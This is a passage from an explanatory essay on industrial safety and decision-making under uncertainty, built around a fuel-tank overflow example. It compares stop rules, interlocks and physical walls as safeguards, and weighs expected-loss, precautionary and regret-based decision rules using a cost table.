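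A rule to stop after any unexplained event can catch behaviour that nobody listed, if it gives a warning first. Paté-Cornell says that several near misses preceded BP's oil well disaster in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and that the crew hoped to avoid a catastrophe because they had not had one yet. Suppose stopping the tank costs £10,000 and a fire costs £50 million. The rule is worth its cost if at least one stop in 5,000 prevents a fire, and the owner can judge that without estimating the total risk. The rule can't prevent harm that comes without warning. If stops are frequent and the events behind them are usually harmless, operators may start explaining events away to avoid stopping. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, can't stop safely.

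The last measure is to block unsafe commands, such as those that analysts find with STPA. For example, software could prevent operators from overriding the shutdown while the high-level switch detects fuel. This works whether the operator is misled, tired or in a hurry, so nobody has to predict why someone would give the command. The block fails if the switch gives a wrong reading or if staff find a way round the block. It can also prevent a useful action in an emergency that its designers didn't foresee. Apostolakis notes that crews often improvise during accidents and find unusual ways to limit the damage, which risk models also leave out.

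### Can extra safeguards make things worse?

Each of these measures can add something new to the system, and Perrow would object that the addition may interact with what is already there. Suppose that a new safeguard prevents half of the tank's 0.0051 overflows a year. If it also caused new overflows more often than about once in 390 years, it would increase the total, and nobody could rule that out by watching one tank.

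The usual advice is to choose simple, separate safeguards because they create fewer interactions. A software interlock on a fuel tank might use the tank's sensor, network, power supply and display, so it could affect or be affected by all four. A wall around the tank can contain spilled fuel without any of them. An owner who can afford only one should probably build the wall if the main worry is behaviour that nobody has listed.

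Siu warns that a cooling system driven by natural circulation may not always work, even though gravity never fails. Real equipment also needs extra parts for testing and maintenance, and even simple systems can behave in complicated ways. For example, the wall could have a drain for rainwater, and someone could leave it open. The wall still has far fewer things to check than the interlock, so the reply seems right as a comparison between safeguards, though it does not guarantee that any of them is safe.

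### Three decision rules and what they cost

Suppose the tank's owner can leave the site unchanged, pay £10,000 a year for an interlock that prevents 80% of unlisted overflows, or stop using the tank and rent storage elsewhere for an extra £40,000 a year. The three analysts in the earlier example estimated one unlisted overflow every 10,020 years, every 220 years and every 30 years, respectively. The table gives the yearly cost of each option, including the average loss from those overflows.

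| Option | 1 in 10,020 years | 1 in 220 years | 1 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | £500 | £23,500 | £172,700 |
| Interlock | £10,100 | £14,700 | £44,500 |
| Rented storage | £40,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |

An owner who acts on expected loss combines the three frequencies. At the earlier combined figure of one overflow in 146 years, the options cost about £35,500, £17,100 and £40,000, and the interlock is the cheapest. If the owner gives the optimist's estimate enough weight that the combined frequency falls below about one overflow in 414 years, changing nothing becomes the cheapest option. If the pessimist is right, that choice costs £172,700 a year.

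Under a precautionary rule, the owner avoids the worst outcome, even if nobody has shown that it is likely. In one version, the owner finds the highest cost in each row of the table and picks the row where it is lowest, which is rented storage at £40,000. The owner may then spend £40,000 a year to avoid a loss of £500. The rented tanks can overflow too, which the table leaves out. Someone can nearly always imagine a worse case, so whoever decides which cases are credible has great influence over the choice.

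Robust rules favour an option that does reasonably well across the whole range. One way to apply them is to calculate regret, which is how much more an option costs than the cheapest one at the same frequency. The interlock's largest regret is about £9,600, compared with £39,500 for rented storage and £132,700 for no change. However, the interlock is not the cheapest choice at either end of the range, and it is robust only within that range. If unlisted overflows happened once in five years, the owner would pay about £217,000 a year with the interlock.

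The interlock does well in this example under two of the three rules, and a robust choice seems sensible when a moderately priced option removes most of the plausible harm. If the owner could only change nothing or close the site, there would be no such compromise, and the owner would have to argue about the probabilities. Robust rules also require an honest range. *Weaknesses and Failures*, a set of conference slides, calls for clearer communication of uncertainty but warns that decision makers often do not welcome the results of wider bounds.

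A single fire could cost £50 million, but none of the averages in the table shows this. Paté-Cornell says there is no right or wrong attitude to such extremes, and that analysts should keep their own attitude out of the estimate. A company that could not survive the fire may reasonably pay for rented storage even if the interlock is cheaper on average. But the company can lose only what it owns, and its neighbours may bear the rest of the loss. A regulator acting for them therefore has reason to demand more caution than the company would choose.
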